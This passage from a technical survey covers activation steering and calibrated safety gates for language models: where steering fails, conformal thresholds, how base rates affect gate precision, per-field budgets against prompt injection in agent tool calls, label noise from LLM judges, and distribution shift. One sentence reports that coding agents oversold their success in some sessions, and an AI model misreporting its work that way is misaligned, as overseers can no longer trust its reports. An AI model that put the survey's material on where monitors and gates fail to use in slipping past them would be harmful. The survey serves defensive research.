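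Part of the cause was the format of the questions. For some behaviours steering worked better when the wanted answer was labelled A, and for others when it was labelled B, even though Tan and colleagues had shuffled the labels before computing the vectors. A gate that classified the subject of each question perfectly would not detect this effect.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found the same thing on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Steering moved about a third of all samples in the wrong direction (3% to 50%, depending on the dataset), even though the average effect was positive for all seven ways of writing the training prompts. These shares include very small shifts, so the share of answers that changed for the worse may be far below a third.

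Research has found that steering is less reliable when the activation differences between paired examples point in many directions, and when the two groups of activations overlap along the vector. A developer can check for both conditions before steering, but the checks identify only which behaviours are unreliable to steer, not the particular inputs on which steering will have the opposite effect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a single direction is too simple a description of some behaviours. Steering that works reliably in one direction may also not do so in the other. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites work showing that models are often easier to steer one way than the opposite way.

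### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

A predictor can track how steering takes effect on a single input. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered replies from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, with 150 target concepts such as using emojis or speaking as a caring peer. A language model classified each reply as missing the concept, successfully steered, or no longer answering the prompt coherently. Depending on the model and method, between 11% and 23% succeeded. These rates average over all the steering strengths they tried, including useless ones, so a tuned strength would do better.

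The predictor has the steered model generate a few tokens, then runs the unsteered model over the same text, so any difference in activations must come from the steering. A classifier made of decision trees predicts the outcome from the size of the difference at several layers and whether it points along the steering vector. For vectors computed as differences of averages, its F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. The classifier was best at detecting excessive steering, catching 87% to 93% of cases, but it mistook 20% to 37% of successes for steering that was too weak.

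A gate could start a reply with steering on, run this check after six tokens, and restart without steering if the check predicted a failure. It is not known whether that would protect good replies. Fan and colleagues define success as a coherent reply that shows the concept, and they excluded every case in which the unsteered reply already showed it. They did not test whether steering would spoil an acceptable reply.

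### MERA: the smallest push that reaches a threshold

Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA) directly measures the effect of steering across a whole task. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025, *To Steer or Not to Steer?*) designed it for tasks with known answers, such as classifying text messages as spam or not spam.

At each layer, a linear probe w·h estimates the model's error, defined as one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. MERA then finds the shortest push v that brings this estimate down to a threshold τ:

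v = 0, if w·h ≤ τ

v = ((τ − w·h)/‖w‖²) w, if w·h > τ

Adding v to h makes the new estimate exactly τ. For example, if the estimate is 0.7, τ is 0.4 and w has length 2, then v has length 0.15 and points in the opposite direction to w. τ therefore determines both when to steer and how far.

The paper also gives a one-line version, in which the multiplier of w is max(0, (τ − w·h)/‖w‖²), but this formula is wrong. Above the threshold, the fraction is negative, so the maximum is zero and steering is off when it should be on. Below the threshold, the formula steers in the direction that raises the estimated error. Replacing the maximum with a minimum corrects it.

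The push is certain to lower the probe's estimate, but the model's real error need not follow. MERA therefore adds a test. Hedström and colleagues try ten values of τ on a calibration set, measure how much each one changes accuracy, and keep only the values whose gain is larger than a margin

√(log(2K/δ)/(2N))

Here K is the number of thresholds, N is the number of calibration examples and δ is the accepted chance of a mistake. MERA picks the threshold with the largest gain among those that pass. If none passes, it turns steering off for the entire task.

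### How large a gain the test requires

With ten thresholds, 500 examples and δ = 0.01, the margin is √(7.60/1000), or 8.7 percentage points. But the proof in the paper's appendix assumes that each example scores between 0 and 1, as it does when the score measures accuracy. When the score measures the change in accuracy, it ranges from −1 to 1, because an example scores 1 if steering corrects the answer, −1 if steering breaks it and 0 otherwise. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is proportional to the range of the scores, so it has to double.

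| Calibration examples | Margin as published | Margin for changes from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.7 points | 17.4 points |
| 250 | 12.3 points | 24.7 points |
| 210 | 13.5 points | 26.9 points |

The experiments used the two smaller sizes. Hedström and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold on one part of the calibration data and testing it on the other as a less conservative option. At this size, splitting the data is more conservative, because testing one threshold on 125 examples with the same inequality requires a gain of 29.1 points.

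An exact test on the answers that changed is much more sensitive. Suppose steering corrects 25 of 250 answers and breaks 5, a net gain of 8 points that fails both versions of the margin. If steering did not help, each changed answer would be at least as likely to be broken as corrected, and the chance of 25 or more corrections among 30 changes would be at most about 0.00016. That is well below the 0.001 allowed for each threshold when ten thresholds share an allowance of 0.01, so the gain passes.

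### Where MERA steered and where it abstained

The table shows each model's accuracy without steering and, in brackets, the change with MERA in percentage points. Zero means that MERA abstained or had no effect. These figures are based on the label the model scores highest immediately after the prompt.

| Model | Yes/no questions | Spam | Sentiment | MMLU, school | MMLU, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
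| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.6 (+35) | 12.8 (+76) | 5.6 (0) | 19.0 (0) | 26.7 (0) |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 43.6 (+25) | 89.2 (0) | 23.6 (0) | 19.5 (+26) | 44.1 (0) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.2 (+23) | 10.8 (0) | 12.4 (+43) | 15.2 (0) | 26.2 (0) |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 64.4 (+5) | 22.4 (0) | 90.0 (+2) | 17.1 (0) | 43.7 (0) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 35.6 (+30) | 35.6 (+53) | 36.4 (0) | 26.7 (0) | 33.2 (0) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct | 32.8 (+36) | 10.8 (+78) | 7.2 (+65) | 31.9 (−0.5) | 20.4 (+8) |

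MERA improved accuracy in 14 of the 30 combinations and reduced it in one, by a single answer. Hedström and colleagues also scored the first label in the model's generated text, which is closer to what a user sees. By that measure, MERA improved accuracy in 10 of the 30.

The calibration seems to prevent serious damage. Steering Llama 3.2 1B at a fixed strength with a logistic probe cut its accuracy on spam from 17.2% to zero by this second way of scoring, while the same probe with MERA's rule and test left accuracy unchanged. However, MERA also lost the 76-point gain that fixed-strength steering had produced by the first way of scoring.

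After steering, all six models scored between 65% and 70% on the yes/no questions, where always answering "no" would score about 67.5%. On spam, the three models that improved ended near 89%, where always answering "spam" would score about 86%. Those three had scored far below 50% on this two-label task before steering, so steering may have done little more than switch them from mostly giving one label to mostly giving the other. The improvement in accuracy is real, so the test correctly passed the intervention, but the same test could mislead when used for a safety gate. On a calibration set made up mostly of harmful requests, a vector that makes the model refuse everything would also show a large gain. Hedström and colleagues suggest trying F1 instead of accuracy on unbalanced tasks. Weighting the calibration examples by how serious an error on each would be, and by their share of real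 traffic, would address the problem more directly.

The experiments also don't appear to have applied the published margin throughout. Gemma 2 2B Instruct already had 90.0% accuracy on sentiment, so steering could add at most ten points, which is less than the 12.3-point margin for 250 examples. Yet the paper reports a two-point gain there instead of an abstention. Unless the calibration examples were much harder than the test examples, the experiments must have used a looser test. Judging by the gains in the table, eight of the fourteen would be well above even the doubled margin.

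### Side effects outside the test

MERA's test measures one score on one task, and Hedström and colleagues warn that steering may damage other abilities. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how widely side effects spread in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers steered about 50 behaviours in each model, one at a time, and had a separate model score every reply on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale.

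Comparing steering vectors is an unreliable way to check for side effects, though developers sometimes do it on the assumption that vectors at right angles don't interfere. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both effects. Across the three models, the best such score explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Low similarity to the refusal direction was no evidence that a vector wouldn't affect refusals.

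Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by using ordinary unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer affects later layers, then applying a probe for each behaviour to the predicted result. For the side effects it flagged as large, their method predicted the direction correctly 68% to 78% of the time. A developer could use these forecasts to choose which behaviours to measure on the calibration set, then require steering to pass on each one. Because the forecasts are averages over prompts, they can't be used to decide which inputs a gate should leave unsteered.

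### A gate that predicts improvement

Steering can pass a test of average accuracy and still ruin many individual cases. If it corrects 30% of answers and breaks 15%, accuracy rises by 15 points. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, built a gate that limits how often steering goes ahead when it would do harm. In their system, a vision-language-action model controls a robot arm by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. A second language model watches the scene and steers the robot by replacing the user's instruction with new ones as the task proceeds, without altering the first model's activations. When the gate abstains, the robot follows the original instruction.

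For each situation they run the robot with and without steering and estimate the improvement:

Δ = success rate with steering − success rate without steering

A small network predicts Δ from the task and the first camera images. Jeong and colleagues collect calibration cases in which steering lowered the success rate and set the gate's threshold at a conformal quantile of the predictions for those cases, so that the gate opens on at most a share α of new harmful cases. They use this threshold rather than zero because the network makes mistakes in unfamiliar scenes.

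The table gives the results at α = 10%. "Other cases" are those in which steering helped or made no difference.

| Setting and threshold | Harmful cases steered | Other cases steered |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, zero | 38.9% | 70.2% |
| Simulation, calibrated | 9.3% | 67.8% |
| Real robot, zero | 61.1% | 100.0% |
| Real robot, calibrated | 2.2% | 99.6% |

Judging by the reported accuracies, steering was harmful in about 43% of the simulated cases. Among the cases where the gate allowed steering, the harmful share fell from about 30% to 10%. Overall success was 70.9% with steering always on, 75.0% with the threshold at zero and 76.0% with the calibrated threshold.

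Calibration thus raised the success rate by only one percentage point, although it cut harmful interventions from 17% of all cases to 4%. The harms it prevented must have been mild on average. Some may not have been real harms, because each Δ comes from a limited number of runs. For example, if steering makes no difference and the robot succeeds 70% of the time, a Δ estimated from 20 runs with steering and 20 without has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The limit also counts a slight loss the same as a total failure, but conformal risk control could weight losses by size.

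The percentages for the real robot are consistent with 90 harmful runs out of 360, which would be all 30 runs in each of three test conditions. If so, the 2.2% is two of those 90 runs and is based on very few distinct situations.

To build the same gate for a steering vector, a developer would generate replies to each calibration input with and without the vector, judge both, and train a probe to predict the difference between the judgements. This takes at least twice as much generation as labelling prompts, and more if the replies vary between samples. The developer can't get these labels from live traffic, because the system produces only one of the two replies to each input.

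### Rescues and harms under pressure

*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for activation steering. A model answers a question about a patient's record, and the user then sends four increasingly forceful messages insisting on a wrong answer. One gate is meant to detect false claims and the other pressure to agree, and each scales its own steering by a value between 0 and 1. On normal questions, the false-claim gate opened about 4% of the time and the pressure gate about 2%.

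Each conversation was run with and without steering. A rescue means the steered model held on to the correct answer for longer, and a harm means it gave in sooner. Across 600 conversations, MedGemma-1.5-4B had 551 rescues and 12 harms, and Gemma-3-12B had 487 rescues and 48 harms. These counts may miss some damage, because if the unsteered model gives in at the first message, steering can't make it give in sooner, however bad the steered reply is.

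Tripathi and colleagues then tested whether the unsteered model's activations differ between harms and rescues. They recorded which attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, respond to related behaviours such as overclaiming, speculation and concession. They compared each conversation's activations with those patterns and trained a linear classifier on the results, keeping conversations about the same patient together when they split the data. The classifier separated harms from rescues with an AUROC of 0.72 on Gemma and 0.71 on MedGemma. They present this as an association, not a cause.

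This classifier would make a poor gate. On MedGemma its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on harms and on rescues, was 69%. If it was equally accurate on both, using it to switch steering off would prevent about 8 harms but lose about 171 rescues. On Gemma it would prevent about 34 harms but lose 140 rescues. This would be worthwhile only if a harm is at least 20 times as bad as a lost rescue on MedGemma, or four times as bad on Gemma. The classifier also uses all four of the user's messages, so it could not be used to decide whether to steer at the first one.

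Having few harmful cases also limits what calibration can guarantee. With 12 harmful cases, the strictest limit the rank rule can support is 1/13, or 7.7%, and the gate would have to stay shut on all 12. Gemma's 48 cases allow a limit of 2.0%. Because a better vector causes harm less often, a developer has to run more conversations to find enough harmful cases for calibration.

Tripathi and colleagues also tested cases where a wrong answer was inserted as the model's own and the user rightly asked it to check the record again. The gates should have stayed shut, but they averaged about 0.5 on Gemma, and on MedGemma they averaged 0.99 for false claims and 0.50 for pressure. Even so, MedGemma rejected information in the record in only 2 of 100 cases, and Gemma never did. A developer who scored these gates by category would count many of the corrections as false interventions, although steering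 caused at most two denials of the record.

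## What a coverage guarantee does not promise

A gate that meets its false intervention budget can still be wrong nearly every time it opens if harmful inputs are rare, because the budget limits only the share of safe inputs that open the gate.

### How rare harms make most openings wrong

The all-layer gate that Kwon and colleagues built for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the signals compared earlier, has a recall of 0.765 and a precision of 0.959 on a test set that is 39.4% harmful. For every 100,000 prompts like those in the test set:

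1. 39,400 prompts are harmful, and the gate opens on 76.5% of them, or 30,141.
2. These make up 95.9% of all openings, so the gate opens 30,141/0.959 = 31,430 times.
3. The remaining 1,289 openings fall on the 60,600 harmless prompts, which gives a false intervention rate of 2.1%.

Now suppose that only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and that the gate's recall and false intervention rate stay the same. Of 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful and the gate opens on about 77 of them. It also opens on 2.1% of the 99,900 harmless prompts, or 2,124. Only 77 of its 2,201 openings, or 3.5%, are correct.

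| Share of prompts that are harmful | Harmful prompts steered, per 100,000 | Harmless prompts steered, per 100,000 | Openings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.4% | 30,141 | 1,289 | 95.9% |
| 8% | 6,120 | 1,956 | 75.8% |
| 1% | 765 | 2,105 | 26.7% |
| 0.1% | 77 | 2,124 | 3.5% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 2,126 | 0.4% |

This gate would meet a 3% budget in every row. The share of openings that prevent a harmful reply is even lower, because Llama already refuses many harmful prompts.

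The gate can still be useful at a precision of 3.5%. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false intervention, opening the gate is better than keeping it closed whenever more than one opening in 101 is correct. But an operator who suspended the account of every user who triggered the gate would be wrong about 96% of the time.

Tightening the budget may not help much. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe text at a false positive rate of 1%. If one input in a thousand were harmful, 3.8% of its alarms would be correct. That is hardly better than Llama's gate, which has twice the false intervention rate, because precision depends on the ratio of recall to the false intervention rate, and this ratio is 40 for the classifier and 36 for the gate. Letting the classifier reason before it answered improved its overall accuracy but cut its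 recall at the 1% limit to 13.8%.

For half of all openings to be correct, the gate's rate of opening on harmful inputs must be 99 times its rate on harmless ones when 1% of inputs are harmful, and 999 times when 0.1% are. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to predicting violence before trial, where validation studies typically report AUROC but rarely report the share of "high-risk" flags that are correct.

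An operator can also increase the proportion of the gate's inputs that are harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as payments. If 1% of interactions are attacks, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions is right in 47.6% of its interventions. If only 0.1% are attacks, that figure falls to 8.3%. The paper also recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible attack rates, because operators rarely know the true rate.

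Estimates of that rate vary with the harm in question. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests monitors that predict whether an agent's actions will end in something unethical, and it assumes a rate of 8%, based on the share of malicious queries in real chatbot traffic. At that rate, 34.9% of Gemma 3 27B's flags would be correct, and it missed 13.9% of the unethical cases. GPT-5.4 raised no false flags but missed 30.8%. Gemma had the higher F1 on the benchmark's own mixture, 0.839 against 0.815, so ranking the monitors by this usual score would favour the one whose flags would mostly be wrong at the 8% rate.

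Malicious queries are only a rough stand-in for harmful behaviour by the model. The post *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* measured the behaviour directly and found that coding agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset. For harmful requests, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies each category's frequency in real conversations by the share of those requests the model doesn't refuse. If 1% of requests are harmful and the model answers a tenth of them, one output in a thousand is harmful.

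### An average can hide a group

The guarantee also holds only on average across inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. With *marginal* coverage of 95%, the predicted range contains the true result for 95% of patients overall, but it could be wrong for every patient under 25 if it is right often enough for older ones. *Conditional* coverage would require 95% for every combination of age, symptoms and history.

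A false intervention budget is also marginal, so a gate that opens on nearly every mathematics problem, as CAST's did, can still meet the budget if such problems are rare. Calibrating on a perfectly representative sample of the traffic wouldn't prevent this.

No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage, meaning coverage at each individual input, without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues attribute the proof to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, who showed that prediction ranges with this guarantee must be infinitely wide on average at almost every point.

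Activations vary almost continuously, so a calibration set almost never contains the exact activation of a new input. However harmful the nearby examples are, the output for this input might be acceptable, and the calibration data can't rule that out without further assumptions. To keep the false intervention rate at 5% for every possible input, a gate must therefore open on any given input with a probability of at most 5%. This limit applies to harmful inputs too, so the gate would do no better than one that opened at random.

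Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, a limit that holds for every group above a certain size. Suppose an operator wants a false intervention rate of at most 5% in any group that makes up at least a tenth of safe inputs. Limiting the overall rate to 0.5% is enough, because even if all the false interventions fell in one such group, its rate would be at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this approach.

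A stricter budget means missing more harmful inputs. In the earlier example with two bell curves two standard deviations apart, tightening the budget from 5% to 0.5% raises the share of harmful inputs missed from 36% to 72%.

### Separate thresholds for chosen groups

A guarantee for each group becomes practical if the operator names in advance the groups, such as mathematics, coding and medical questions. Each group then gets its own calibration set and threshold, and the ordinary rank argument applies within that group. If groups overlap, the construction by Barber and colleagues uses the most cautious threshold among the groups that contain the input.

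The main drawback is the amount of data needed. At 95% confidence, a 1% budget requires at least 299 safe examples, so ten groups need 2,990. If the operator wants 95% confidence that *all ten* groups are within budget, each needs 528 examples under a Bonferroni correction, or 5,280 in total. The operator would have to sample about 52,800 safe requests to get 528 from a group that makes up 1% of safe traffic, unless there is another way to find that group's examples.

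Separate thresholds protect only the groups the operator thought of, and they can't help a group for which the intervention itself fails. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested a gated refusal intervention across languages and sorted the harmful prompts that still got through by cause. On Gemma, the gate had mostly failed to open, and calibrating its threshold would address most of the failures. On Qwen, the gate had mostly opened correctly but the model answered anyway, and Llama had both problems.

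### Confident mistakes in the worst group

Sending uncertain cases to a reviewer can widen the accuracy gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* for classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. They used five datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes with the right label, such as chest tubes in X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung. The classifiers did worst on groups where the cue pointed to the wrong label.

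Rejecting more cases raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rejecting half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. On CelebA, where the classifier identifies hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier rejected more cases. Results on the other three datasets, including one of toxic comments, were mixed.

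To explain this, Jones and colleagues define a prediction's margin as its confidence if it is right and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. A classifier with threshold τ keeps correct predictions with margins of at least τ and wrong predictions with margins of −τ or less, and rejects everything in between.

Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier is right on 84% of that group, and with τ = 1 it is right on 96% of the cases it keeps. In a second group with mean −0.25 and the same standard deviation, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%, because the classifier's mistakes there are more confident than its correct answers. Jones and colleagues proved that for symmetric curves of this kind, accuracy before any rejection determines whether rejecting cases helps or hurts.

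A safety gate with a review band works the same way, since it decides confident cases without a reviewer. If a probe is confidently wrong about security researchers, widening the band will send reviewers many other people's requests while the gate keeps blocking the researchers. Jones and colleagues first trained the classifier to be about equally accurate in every group, then let it abstain. Abstaining then improved accuracy in all groups, but this training requires group labels.

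### A budget for each part of a tool call

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies group thresholds to the separate arguments, or fields, of an agent's tool calls. An email the agent reads may properly influence the text of its reply, but it should never change the recipient. The paper sorts fields into roles, such as target (a recipient or payment account), credential, command and content. A field is violated if untrusted text changes it against the user's intent.

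Their gate scores a field by its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. If the score exceeds the threshold for the field's role, the gate restores a trusted value where one exists, and otherwise blocks or escalates the field. The budget limits missed interventions, meaning the share of all fields in a role that are violated and still get through.

If a role makes up a share p of all fields, an overall budget of α allows a violation rate of up to α/p in that role. Target fields were about 12% of the total, so an overall budget of 1% could allow violations in about 8% of them. To keep the role's violation rate within α, a controller that receives only overall losses has to use a budget of αp. Barber and colleagues found the same requirement for unnamed groups. On the InjecAgent benchmark, a single threshold with a 10% overall budget let through violations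 in 2.9% of fields, but these included every attacked target field.

Some roles were too rare to have their own threshold. The calibration sets held 145 to 531 target fields per model, enough for a 1% budget on average, but at most 22 credential fields. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The guarantee covers the pool as a whole, so the rate for credentials could exceed 1% if the rates for the other two roles stayed well below it.

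The method was tested on recorded runs of six models in AgentDojo, a benchmark with four suites of tools for banking, office work, Slack and travel. Calibrating on three suites and testing on the fourth gave 24 combinations of model and test suite, each with a 2% limit on target violations. The conformal guarantee doesn't extend to an unseen suite, so this test is purely empirical.

| Thresholds | Combinations within budget | Worst target violation rate | Benign fields changed or blocked |
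|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| One conformal threshold, overall budget | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |
| Fixed threshold per role | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| Conformal threshold per role | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |

The separate conformal thresholds were the only ones to meet the limit every time, but they interfered with 42.2% of benign fields. A gate that blocked everything would also meet the limit 24 times out of 24. The comparison with the single conformal threshold is somewhat unfair, because that method apparently had an overall budget of 10%. In another test, Rahman and colleagues set four single-threshold methods a 1% limit on target violations. Each method exceeded the limit on at least one model, while separate thresholds never went above 0.3%.

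Users would notice the difference in how many tasks the agents complete. Under attack, the agents completed 35.1% of tasks without any defence. With separate thresholds, they completed 25.2% if the gate restored trusted values and 9.9% if it rejected the flagged calls. These are estimates from recorded runs, in which the agent could not try another approach.

The drift test added growing amounts of noise to the gate's scores over nine stages, again with a 2% limit. Target violations rose from 1.7% to 5.7% with one fixed threshold, but stayed between 0.1% and 0.5% with separate thresholds recalibrated at every stage. Rahman and colleagues report conflicting results for separate thresholds that stay fixed. In one part of the paper, violations remain between 0.5% and 1.0% throughout, while in another they pass 2% once the score distribution has shifted far enough. The test is therefore clearer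 evidence for using separate thresholds than for when to recalibrate them.

A recalibrated gate can also stay within budget while being nearly useless. When attackers avoided copying their text word for word, the score's AUROC fell to 0.39, worse than guessing. The recalibrated gate let through violations in 0.04% of target fields, but it changed or blocked 84% of benign fields.

Rare harms also distort this budget. In the recorded runs, attackers had reached 85% to 94% of the target fields. If they reached only 1% in a deployment, a gate that never opened would satisfy the 2% limit. Rahman and colleagues point out that calibrating on attacked fields alone avoids this, because the limit then applies to the share of *attacks* that succeed.

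### When a judge supplies the labels

Conformal calibration assumes its labels are correct. Many developers use a language model as a judge to label outputs as acceptable or harmful, and the false-intervention budget then covers only the outputs that the judge labels acceptable.

Kwon and colleagues used two judges to measure how often the same replies from Llama 3.1 8B leaked harmful information. GPT-4o flagged 7.7% of the replies and GPT-4o-mini flagged 15.8%. The two judges agreed on 90.3%. GPT-4o also matched the majority of three human annotators on 98% of 200 replies in a separate check, so we will assume that it is right.

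Out of 1,000 replies, 923 are then acceptable. At the rates above, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flags about 89 of these and wrongly accepts about 8 harmful replies, so its "safe" set contains 842 replies. A gate calibrated to a 5% budget on that set opens on about 42 of them. But the 89 wrongly flagged replies are probably the ones that sound most alarming, and the gate may well score them highly too. If it opens on all 89, it wrongly intervenes on up to 131 of the 923 acceptable replies, or 14.2%.

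In general, if the judge rejects a share u of acceptable outputs, the true false intervention rate can be as high as

u + (1 − u)α

A fresh test set labelled by the same judge would still show 5%. If the 89 replies had ordinary scores, the true rate would also be about 5%, so how far it is from 5% depends on whether the judge and the gate make the same mistakes. They are most likely to do so when the same judge labelled the probe's training data.

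Experiments with random label errors are more reassuring. In *SCOPE* (2026), which calibrates language models that compare pairs of answers, flipping up to 20% of the calibration labels never pushed the error rate above its 10% limit, but many of the systems gave almost no verdicts. In *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters a vision-language model's claims, flipping up to 15% of the labels raised abstention from 25% to 77%.

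If 2% of accepted answers are wrong and 10% of labels are flipped at random, the apparent error rate is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6%, so a threshold that is well within a 10% error budget appears to exceed it. A judge's errors are not random in this way. *IntroConformal* warns that systematic bias could make the threshold too permissive, and *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that label errors can raise or lower the true coverage.

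*Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the correct threshold from noisy labels when the noise level is known. The method assumes that, for a given true label, errors are equally likely on every input. This assumption fails if the judge that assigns the labels makes more errors on inputs that contain alarming words.

A better remedy is to check the judge against people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set a confidence threshold that limits the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives. If the judge's confidence is too low, it searches the web, and if its confidence is still too low, it passes the case to a person. Anyone who builds a calibration set this way has to include the cases passed to people, because dropping them would remove the hardest examples and recreate the problem of the 89 missing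 replies.

The operator can allow for the judge's errors by giving the gate a stricter error budget. If the judge accepts every output in a random sample of 149 that people labeled acceptable, then with 95% confidence it rejects at most 2% of acceptable outputs. Calibrating the gate to 3% instead of 5% then keeps the worst-case error rate at 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or just under 5%. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% or more of acceptable outputs, no budget is strict enough to keep the worst case below 5%, and people will have to label the calibration set themselves.

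## When deployment differs from the calibration data

An error budget holds only while the gate receives the kind of input that its operator calibrated it on. Suppose an operator calibrates a gate to open on 5% of safe requests. A school then signs up, and its pupils send mathematics problems, which the calibration set did not contain. These make up 20% of safe traffic, and the gate opens on 60% of them, which is still better than CAST managed on mathematics. If the other requests stay the same, the false intervention rate becomes

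0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%

The operator did the calibration correctly, but the proof assumes that the new input and the calibration examples are exchangeable. The school's problems could never have been among the calibration examples, so the proof does not apply to them.

We can still bound how often the gate will open if we know how much the traffic has changed. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Replacing a fifth of the traffic puts the new distribution at most 0.2 from the old one. The gate opening is one such event, so its probability can rise by at most 20 percentage points, from 5% to 25%. The 16% in the example is within this bound, and a gate that opened on every mathematics problem would reach 24%.

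A stricter budget wouldn't solve the problem, because the bound would allow a rate of 20% on the new traffic even if the gate never opened on the old traffic. The operator has to learn something about the new requests to get a tighter bound.

### Reweighting the calibration examples

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the guarantee for one kind of change. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its label does not. For a gate, this means that any given prompt is as likely as before to get an acceptable reply from the unmodified model. Each calibration example x then gets the weight

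w(x) = probability of x in deployment / probability of x in the calibration data

The operator sets the threshold as before, but adds up weights instead of counting examples.

If the calibration set has no mathematics at all, the denominator is zero and reweighting cannot help. Suppose instead that 10 of 1,000 calibration examples are mathematics problems like the school's. Each of them gets a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20, and each other example gets 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. If six of the ten problems open the gate at the old threshold, they carry 12% of the total weight. The operator can then see that the threshold exceeds the 5% budget and must be raised.

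The drawback is that the result depends heavily on ten examples. If only four of them had happened to open the gate, they would have carried 8% of the weight instead of 12%. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²

which is about 215 here, so the 1,000 examples give roughly the precision of 215.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables and an allowed error rate of 10%. Averaged over 5,000 random splits, the error rate was 9.8% without a shift and 17.8% with one. Weighting brought the rate under shift down to 9.2%, but the rate then varied more from split to split, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

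An operator rarely knows the true weights but can estimate them from unlabelled traffic, usually by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs and using the odds that an input came from deployment as its weight. In the same experiment, estimated weights gave an error rate of 9.0%. Estimating weights from activations is much harder, because a classifier given thousands of numbers may separate the two sets almost perfectly, which makes some weights enormous. Even with five variables, one of the classifiers gave a probability of 1 in about 2% of cases, which implies an infinite weight, and Tibshirani and colleagues had to cap its probabilities. If the shift changes only the mix of topics, the operator can avoid extreme weights by estimating them from the topic alone, as in the example.

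### Giving old examples less weight

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, assumed nothing about how the data had changed. The operator chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, usually lower for older ones. The error rate can then exceed the budget by at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the data changes if calibration example i swaps places with the new input. For independent data, dᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is the total variation distance between the two examples' distributions.

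Suppose the operator adds 200 labelled examples from current traffic to 1,000 from before the school arrived. For the old examples, d is at most 0.2, so dᵢ is at most 0.36. For the recent ones, dᵢ is zero. With equal weights, the bound on the excess is 30 percentage points. Giving the old examples a weight of 0.05 reduces the bound to 7 points. Dropping them reduces it to zero but leaves only 200 examples.

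With equal weights and no recent examples, this formula would allow an excess of 36 points, which is worse than the simpler argument's 20. But the formula covers data that drifted while the operator was collecting it, and the simpler argument applies only if all the calibration examples come from one source. A sharper version of the formula compares only the scores. If the mathematics problems had scored like ordinary requests, the excess would have been near zero, however different the prompts looked.

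Fixed weights keep the guarantee intact if there was no shift, and they tolerate small shifts of any kind. But their bound is useful only if d is small, and the operator usually can't measure d. Likelihood-ratio weights can correct even a large shift exactly, but only if it is a covariate shift and the ratio is right.

### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

A third approach changes the threshold as results come in. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep a working budget αₜ, from which they compute the current threshold. Applied to the gate, the update after each safe input would be

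αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

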